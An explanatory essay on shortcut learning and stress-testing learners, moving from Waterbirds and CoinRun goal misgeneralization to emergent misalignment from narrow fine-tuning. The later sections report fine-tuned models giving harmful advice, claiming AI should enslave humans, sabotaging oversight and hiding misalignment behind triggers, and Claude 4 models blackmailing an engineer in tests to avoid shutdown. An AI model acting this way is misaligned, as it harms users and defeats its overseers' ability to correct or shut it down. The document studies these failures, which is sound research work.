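The held-out score was accurate for apples from the same source. The colour rule made no mistakes on 200 apples, so by the rule of three its error rate on such apples is below about 1.5%. But a random split copies any gap in the collection into both parts. The rule "apple if round" would also have scored 100%, as would any other rule that fits the sample. If one of the 1,000 apples had been green, it would have had only a one in five chance of landing in the held-out part, and even then the colour rule would have scored 99.5% on the apples.

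Held-out tests catch learners that have only memorised their examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort rules by which tests they pass. Some rules that fit the training sample also pass a held-out test. Fewer still work on *out-of-distribution cases*, the kinds that the process behind the training sample would rarely or never produce. A rule that relies on a shortcut passes the held-out test but fails on these cases.

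Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the answer. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The held-out pictures could not eliminate any of these rules because all three fit them too. Pictures with mixed-up sizes would eliminate the pixel count.

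The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Held-out scans from the original hospitals would have contained the same tokens. Rats have managed something similar. They seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint. (Geirhos and colleagues had this story from another scientist and cite no published study.)

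### Finding the empty cells

To find a fault like this, the tester needs cases that the collection does not contain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term *stress test* for an evaluation on inputs designed to reveal how a rule behaves. A tester can proceed in five steps:

1. Tabulate the answers against the features and look for combinations with few or no examples.
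2. Collect or build cases for those combinations.
3. Make pairs of cases that differ only in the suspect feature.
4. Report *group accuracy*, the accuracy for each combination of answer and feature.
5. Train several copies of the learner and see where they disagree.

For the fruit, the first step gives a table with two empty cells.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pear | 0 | 1,000 |

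The tester needs examples for both, because green apples alone would not rule out "red or round".

A table can only include features that someone thought to record, and nobody studying pneumonia would have thought to record metal tokens. Recording everything wouldn't help either. Ten yes/no features and two possible answers give 2,048 cells, more than the number of fruits in the collection, so most of the empty cells would mean nothing. The tester has to choose a few features to check, such as those that the selection process may have held fixed, and simple ones like colour or background, which networks tend to prefer.

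### Moving the coin

The video game CoinRun shows how much one missing kind of case can matter. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well game-playing programs, or agents, cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so a tester can hold out any number of them, but the coin is at the far right in every one. An agent that has learned to reach the coin would therefore score the same as one that has learned only to run to the right.

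Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The only reward was for reaching the coin. The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

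Running to the end fits two further rules, "keep moving right" and "go to the end wall". To separate them, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same levels.

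The researchers also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and higher shares improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

The 2% figure doesn't hold for every task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Similarly, the linear program still put some weight on colour after its examples included an exception, the green apple.

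A test case is useful only if the rival rules lead to different results on it, and in CoinRun they often do not, because an agent running to the right may collect the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and compared their agents with that figure. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than an agent would miss an invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the small difference may have come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

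Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes tested something close to a choice between colour and shape. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, and then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both. Someone who builds cases for an empty cell has to decide the right answers without help from the sample.

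### Changing only the suspect feature

A green apple may differ from the red ones in size or variety as well as colour, so a mistake on it does not prove that colour was the cause. A matched pair of photographs is better evidence. The tester copies a photograph of a red apple, recolours the apple green in the copy, and compares the learner's answers. If the answers differ and the editing changed only the colour, colour must have affected them. Recolouring can easily remove shadows or leave a visible outline, so it helps to edit some apples from one shade of red to another as a control.

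Getting the same answer for a red apple and an otherwise identical green one does not prove that a learner has the right rule. A learner that calls everything an apple would pass every such test on apples. A learner may also rely on colour too weakly for it to change the answer in an easy case. The program that weighted colour by 2/3 and shape by 5/3 got misshapen green apples wrong. For an apple of typical shape, though, changing red to green only lowers the score from 7/3 to 1, and the answer is still "apple". A tester who used only apples of typical shape would have wrongly concluded that colour didn't matter. Comparing the scores would reveal the effect.

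D'Amour and colleagues used scores in this way to test language programs for stereotypes about jobs. The programs rated how similar in meaning "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking", and how similar it was to "a man is walking". A program that did not associate doctors with either sex should give both pairs the same rating on average.

### Birds on the wrong background

Once every cell has cases, the tester can report the accuracy for each. In the orchard, the colour rule scores 80% overall, but 100% on red apples and 0% on green ones. The group figures would stay the same in an orchard with a different share of green apples, but the overall score would change. It would be 95% if 5% of the apples were green, and 50% if half were.

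The best-known demonstration uses an image collection called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds were in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds were in front of a forest, while the rest had the opposite background. In the test images, half of each kind of bird had the unusual background, so that there were enough of these cases to measure accuracy on them reliably.

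The researchers took a standard image network already trained on other pictures and trained it further on these in the usual way, by minimising its average error. They did much the same with photographs of celebrities, in which hair colour was correlated with sex, and with pairs of sentences, for which a language network judged whether one sentence followed from the other. In the sentence pairs, words such as "never" tended to appear in contradictions. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training sample.

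| Collection | Rarest group in training | Average test accuracy | Test accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Celebrity faces | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs | Sentences that follow but contain a negation, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy can hide failures on rare groups because those groups hardly affect it. Waterbirds on land made up only 1.2% of the training images, so a network that got all of them wrong could still have classified 98.8% of the images correctly.

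The networks' training samples included every combination, and the networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right even in the worst group. Group accuracy on the training sample would therefore not have shown that the networks had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones.

A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on its worst group. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the Waterbirds images, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points, to 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. Training with a strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% accuracy on average and 21.3% in the worst group.

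Later experiments also found this gap, though its exact size differed. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network given ordinary training on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 98.08% and an accuracy of 70.65% on its worst group. The same network's average was 88.09% when all four groups counted equally. Averages reported for Waterbirds are therefore comparable only if they were weighted the same way.

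Group accuracy can mislead when the groups are small. If a learner gets all ten green apples right, its error rate on green apples could still be as high as 26%, by the exact 95% bound that the rule of three approximates. With many small groups, the worst one will also look bad by chance. If the true accuracy is 90% in each of twenty groups of ten examples, at least one group will score 70% or less about three times in four.

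A group can also contain too few kinds of thing. If all the green apples in the test are Granny Smiths, a good score on them is weak evidence that the learner can handle other green varieties. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the rare group. Most of the training methods compared then did notably worse on their worst group, although many were designed to do well on it. Errors in the test can also lower a score, and the paper reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels as well.

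### Copies that agree until the test changes

Building test cases requires some idea of what to look for. Comparing several copies of a learner requires less prior knowledge, because disagreement between them can reveal a question that the training sample didn't settle.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different rules with equally good held-out scores. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from the early data, but not β or D separately.

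With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2. In the first case, each infected person initially infects βD = 3 others, and the standard formula for this model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.4 others and the peak is under 5%. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so testing them on held-out days from those weeks would not show which is right. A program may return either one, depending on the value of D where it starts its search.

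The researchers found the same pattern in practical systems. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, a number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their held-out accuracy was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, their accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The held-out scores were poor predictors of which copies would do better on the altered images.

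Larger models had the problem too. Thirty copies of a network first trained on about 300 million images averaged 86.2% on the held-out test, again with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On images with strongly altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

In a medical example, ten copies of a program learned to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs taken with four types of camera. Their accuracy varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for each of the first four cameras but differed markedly in how trustworthy their probabilities were for the fifth, and a hospital with that camera could have received either copy.

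The copies of the language program differed in how much they relied on stereotypes. For each copy, the researchers measured how much more similar each job was to "woman" than to "man", then correlated this difference with the share of women in that job in the United States. Across copies that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some of the variation in such tests is noise from small groups. In the same paper, the accuracy of ten copies of a program that classifies skin conditions varied more within particular skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain the variation for one of the two skin types where it was clearest. The evidence of a real difference was moderate for the other, with a p-value of 0.03, and the researchers called these results exploratory.

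Agreement between copies can be misleading, because they may all share the same fault. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin whichever random seed the researchers used, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The sample was consistent with more than one goal, but the training method produced the same one every time. Copies will also share a shortcut if it improves the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around worrying lesions. Any copy that ignored the ink would have lost useful information about the training images, but the ink would be missing when the program had to make the judgement itself.

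According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have since applied stress tests of this kind in fields including medical imaging, clinical prediction and language programs. The paper also describes a method that compares explanations for the copies' answers, which might reveal a difference between two copies even when their answers match.

### When nobody can list the sample

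In a collection of 2,000 fruits, a tester can count the green apples. But large models train on hundreds of millions of images or more, so a kind of case that the tester believes is missing may have millions of examples.

CLIP is a model that learns from images and their captions on the web, which include many drawings. It did well on sketches and paintings, while earlier image networks trained on photographs did badly on them. Many researchers took this as evidence that CLIP could generalise to styles outside its training sample, but it may have done well because the sample already included those styles.

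An earlier study removed training images that were very similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that around 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images had remained in the training sample. They instead removed all images of this kind. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, along with samples from the usual test collections, and trained classifiers to separate photographs from *renditions*, their term for images such as sketches, paintings and clip art. From about 200 million web images, they extracted 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Several of the rendition tests contained quite a few photographs, which they also removed.

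They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut the model's accuracy on them by more than half but did not reduce its accuracy on photographs. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with the full 57 million, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing style.

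Some ability did carry over. A model with more photographs in its training set also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. However, the 17.8% may be slightly too high. The researchers set their classifier to be 98% precise, so about a million of the 57 million "photographs" could have been something else. They expect the result to hold for larger training sets and other styles, but they tested only this division and no training set larger than 57 million images.

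A model may score well on an unusual kind of case, such as sketches, either because it learned a rule that extends to them or because it saw many of them in training. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants to classify sketches, but it does matter to someone who treats the score as evidence that the model will handle other kinds of case that really are missing from the training data.

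### Dogs with five legs

Researchers can get cases that are rare even on the web by making pictures of things that hardly exist. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of well-known animals, and people discarded any picture in which the extra leg was unclear. That left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had.

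On average, the models were right 2.12% of the time. The best, GPT-4.1, got 9.52%, and two got none right. They answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures. The researchers also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns, and the models' average accuracy across all seven kinds of task was 17.05%. About three-quarters of their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from a model that relied on what is usual, such as three stripes for a four-striped Adidas logo.

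This resembles the learner that answers "red" whenever someone asks an apple's colour, except that the models had been given the picture. Failure to detect the legs does not seem to be the main explanation. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' image-processing parts identified the leg count with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was available but the final answer did not reflect it. Removing the background raised average accuracy across the tasks to 38.14%, which suggests that the familiar scene helped trigger the familiar answer. Asking the models to check their answers hardly helped, and neither did showing them examples of animals with extra legs.

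Knowledge of the world doesn't explain all of the errors. In one task, the researchers invented grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, then altered one cell. No model could have memorised these grids, but 43% of the answers about the altered cell matched the pattern. Some people also found the tasks hard, with scores ranging from about 45% to 96% under time limits.

The paper reports similar failures for GPT-5 and Grok-4, which appeared later in 2025. *CounterCount* (2026) examined how prior knowledge affects the way vision-language models count. These models change quickly, so a score of 2% in 2025 is a poor guide to how a current one will perform. Anyone who depends on such a model for counting can repeat the test with a few dozen edited pictures.

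### Whether an artificial test matters

A sceptic could object that these tests prove little, because a tester who is free to invent cases can make any learner fail. Nobody will ask a model about a five-legged dog, and real photographs do not show gulls pasted into bamboo forests.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their image networks on ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of ordinary objects in unusual positions and settings. Compared with the standard test, scores varied about twice as much among copies of the smaller network and five times as much among copies of the larger one. Both increases are much smaller than the twentyfold increase for pixelated images, so artificial changes can exaggerate how much copies will differ in ordinary use.

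But several of the failures occurred on real cases. The pneumonia classifier did badly on scans from real hospitals, and the retina program's copies differed on photographs from a real camera. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 versions of a program that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, as redness and roundness did in the fruit sample, so the versions could use different variants and predict equally well for British people. Their accuracy varied far more for people in the same database outside the British group, and a version's accuracy on British people barely predicted its accuracy on the others.

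Artificial cases can identify the cause of a failure because they separate features that normally occur together. Waterbirds can show that the background affects the answer, whereas real photographs of gulls in woods might also differ in lighting or distance. Accuracy on artificial cases does not measure how often the learner will be wrong in use. To estimate that, the tester has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the target population. The colour rule fails on every green apple, so it is wrong about 20% of the apples in the orchard but only 0.1% in a town where one apple in a thousand is green.

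A very low overall error rate may be unacceptable if the learner is used mainly for the unusual cases. Suppose a factory uses a model to count the screws in each part, and one part in a hundred is missing a screw. A model that always gives the usual number would be right 99% of the time but miss every faulty part.

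## Predicting what a language model learns from narrow fine-tuning data

Unlike the apple learner, which knew nothing about fruit before it saw its sample, a language model has already processed an enormous amount of text before it is given a few thousand examples of a particular task. Developers first *pretrain* it to predict the next word in this text, which mentions green apples, computer viruses, and both good and bad doctors. They or their customers may then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples.

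Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on a few thousand examples adds little to what it knows. It mostly changes which of its existing abilities and habits the model uses by default. When a new case differs from all the fine-tuning examples, the model can still respond in many ways it picked up in pretraining, and fine-tuning may have made some of these more likely. The rule it learns can therefore be much broader than the fine-tuning data.

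### Three rules that fit the same code

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on requests for ordinary Python functions. Every answer is code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for and the answer doesn't mention. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone with access to the computer change the copy. At least three rules fit this sample.

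| Rule | Request for a Python function | Question about an unhappy marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | Insecure code | Ordinary advice |
| Act harmfully | Insecure code | Harmful advice |
| Do careless work | Insecure code | Careless advice |

The rules agree on every coding request, and the missing case is a question that has nothing to do with code.

"The user wants code" is a constant feature of the fine-tuning data, like redness in the task with apples and tomatoes. An inductive bias towards ignoring constant features led to the right answer in that task, but here it would lead a model to act harmfully everywhere. We need an experiment to find out which rule a large language model learns.

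### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In an experiment first reported in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

The researchers then gave it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a second model to score each answer for harmfulness and coherence, and discarded the incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's answers included a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and a claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers use the term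 *emergent misalignment* for cases when training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations.

The harmful behaviour carried over to other subjects, but the model still answered harmlessly four times out of five, so neither "write insecure code" nor "act harmfully" describes the result exactly. The 20% rate of harmful answers is an average over eight questions that the researchers selected, so it does not estimate how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

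Three control experiments narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning examples | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | An ordinary function | Code with a security hole | Yes |
| Secure code | An ordinary function | Sound code | No |
| Insecure code on request | Code with a security hole, for example for teaching | The same insecure code | No |
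| Jailbreak training | Something harmful | The harmful thing requested | No |

The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The jailbreak control was a model trained to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refused them. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusal behavior.

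The teaching control is the most informative because it keeps the answers the same and changes only the requests. The model trained on it did not become misaligned, which suggests that the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. Someone who writes vulnerable code for a security class is being helpful, so these examples also fit the rule "do what the user asks". Betley and colleagues conclude that the examples' implied intent matters as well as their content.

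The control doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. If the original model would already have written insecure code for a teacher, these examples would have changed it little, because training makes only small changes when the model's errors are small. Either way, someone who read only the answers in the two datasets could not have predicted that just one of them would cause misalignment.

### Bad advice, numbers and rewards

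The effect doesn't depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot in a dataset, had a slightly larger effect.

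In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice also gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside their training subject.

Fine-tuning on lists of numbers can make a language model misaligned. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction from the data. The 14,927 sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on them became misaligned, especially when the test questions had a format similar to the number tasks. Sequences generated without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

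Wang and colleagues also got the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and received only a score that was higher for wrong ones. This suggests that the effect doesn't come simply from copying a hidden attitude of the other language model that wrote all the fine-tuning answers. Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, they take the result as a sign that the broad rule is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

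Individually harmless examples can also produce the effect. Studies cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) induced it with examples such as aesthetic preferences and facts that together imply a particular persona. Checking each example on its own would miss the pattern in such a dataset.

Not every flawed dataset causes broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The clearest results so far come from synthetic data. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

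### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

One proposed explanation is that gradient descent reaches the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. The arithmetic from the fruit example shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two weights. Weight a increases a general tendency to cause harm, while weight b increases only the tendency to leave security holes in code. If the pretrained model already links insecure code strongly to harm, each unit of a might add 3 to the model's tendency to write such code, and each unit of b only 1. Fitting the sample then requires 3a + b ≥ 1.

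This is the same condition as for colour and shape, so the solution with the smallest sum of squares is again a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On a question about marriage, only a has an effect, contributing 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The tendency to cause harm there is almost as strong as the tendency to write insecure code, although the sample contained no questions about marriage.

A purely narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, also fits every example and doesn't affect marriage advice, but gradient descent would normally reach it only if other examples kept a at zero.

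The result depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If insecure code and harm were only weakly linked, so that a unit of a added 1 and a unit of b added 3, the contribution to marriage advice would be 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a real model has billions of weights, but the calculation suggests that how broad a rule the model learns depends on associations that aren't visible in the fine-tuning data.

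In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well while leaving the model better behaved on other subjects. This only weakly supports the explanation, because these schedules may have missed a narrow solution.

The original model's internal activity while it read a test question could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. So the original model contains some information about where the harm will appear, and a developer could in principle look for it before fine-tuning.

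Stopping training early does not seem to solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps during fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code on the misalignment measures after about 40 steps. The two groups' code already differed in security by then, but the insecure-code models were still improving at their task, so stopping at that point would have left the task partly unlearned.

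They also fine-tuned the pretrained version of the same model, which had not been trained to be a helpful assistant. It answered every question with code, so the researchers rewrote the test questions as parts of a web application. It still became misaligned, so the effect does not require safety training. Its rate of misalignment was higher than the assistant version's, but this comparison is less reliable because misalignment in that setting is hard to distinguish from the insecure code the model was trained to write.

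### A direction that corresponds to a persona

Another explanation is that the general tendency is a kind of character the model learned to represent during pretraining. Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of character, and a model has to represent them to predict what each will say next. A character who gives dangerous medical advice probably gives bad advice about money too. Strengthening the model's representation of such a character would help it fit the fine-tuning examples, but would also change its answers to other questions.

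Wang and colleagues tested this by examining GPT-4o's internal activity, which at any layer is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks each such list down into a few components from a large collection, in this case 2.1 million. Each component corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. The test had four steps:

1. Compare how active each component was before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and keep the 1,000 that increased most.
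2. Add each of these to the original model's activity and see whether it starts to give misaligned answers.
3. Subtract it from the activity of the misaligned models and see whether they improve.
4. Look up the texts in which the component is most active, to find out what it represents.

Ten components had a strong effect in both directions. The strongest was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". The increase in its activity after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their main experiments. Several other components were associated with sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

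A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, also showed a more direct sign. After training that rewarded wrong answers, its working sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable components in four models with publicly available weights, so the finding isn't confined to one company's model. Strengthening individual components in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and altering them in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for texts related to these components and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

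The steering experiments are good evidence that these components influence misaligned answers, but weaker evidence that a fine-tuned model adopts a single character. Wang's team chose the ten components because they affected misalignment, and a label such as "toxic persona" is an interpretation of the texts that activate one of them. Strengthening the "toxic persona" component made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm component did increase them. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. "Act harmfully" therefore covers several broad rules, and the data affect which one a model learns.

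This explanation is compatible with the idea that the broad rule is easier to learn. The components could make it easier by giving fine-tuning a few directions that change many answers at once. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the competing accounts on different models and datasets, so their results aren't yet directly comparable.

### Models that hardly change

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. A wider comparison does not show the problem growing with each generation, although these results might suggest that it does.

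Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight publicly available models on thirteen datasets, which made 104 combinations. They replaced the usual handful of questions with 3,202 test items about eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each dataset, they removed items on the subject of the training data. They compared the rate r of each bad behaviour before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards, using the measure

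(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

This is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the result is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the rate went from 0% to 50%.

The average over behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The two most recently released models changed least. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same requests with good answers. These models showed almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the change.

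The result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that it is safer. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. In this model, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so they may have had less influence than in the other models. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment could be incompetence. With only one training run per combination, it is unclear how much another random seed would have changed the results.

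A misalignment score of zero on a few questions doesn't show that a model learned the narrow rule. Fine-tuning the eight models on the insecure-code dataset, which started this line of research, produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions, but the same fine-tuned models had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination in the larger test. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

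Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question more directly whether the effect is robust. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky kind again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

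Answer length always varied with safety in these data, as colour had varied with kind of fruit, so the model's recovery could have depended on either length or safety. Rao and colleagues' results show that a conclusion about what the model learned from "safe" data needs a control for superficial differences. They don't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion, because Rao and colleagues still reproduced it. Sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had proposed as an internal sign of misalignment, also didn't consistently track the model's behaviour. That test did not concern the persona components.

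### Ordinary data, familiar contexts and explanations

The obvious remedy for a narrow sample is to add ordinary examples, but adding them on the same subject addresses a different problem from adding them on other subjects. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of question, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure, while for health advice 25% bad answers were enough. The toxic-persona component was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. These mixtures made the sample less consistent, but they did not include ordinary answers on other subjects.

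In the example with two weights, enough harmless answers on other subjects would keep a at zero and leave only the narrow habit. In practice, such answers may teach the model to be harmful only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that diluting misaligned training data with benign data reduced misalignment on standard tests. But when the context contained a suitable trigger, the models showed the same broad misalignment as models trained without the benign data. Later training on helpful and harmless conversations had a similar result.

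A model would behave this way if it had learned a rule with an extra condition, like "red and round". The rule "act harmfully when the situation resembles the bad examples" fits both the bad and the ordinary examples. The ordinary examples rule out "always act harmfully", but they cannot rule out every conditional rule of this kind.

The format of a question can act as such a condition even when nobody has added ordinary data. When Betley and colleagues repeated their test but asked for answers formatted as Python code, misalignment increased in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had shown none on the original questions. A tester should therefore ask unrelated questions in the format of the fine-tuning data as well as in plain language.

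Explaining the examples can also change what a model learns from them, as the teaching control did. Researchers use this in a method called *inoculation prompting*. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. The examples then fit the rule "do this when told to", so training is less likely to teach the model to do it at other times. The method reduced misalignment on standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* found that some triggers still produced it, and that these triggers can be hard to predict. The instruction may have become another condition in the rule, one that contexts without its exact wording can also meet.

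### Safety training that stayed in the conversation

A model can also generalise too little from fine-tuning. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had learned to behave well in conversation, but almost none of their safety training involved *tool use*, in which a model takes actions such as reading and sending emails. In tests that gave them control of a fictional company's email, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

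Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's own account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety data. They suggest that where this data gave the model too little guidance, it fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about misbehaving AI systems.

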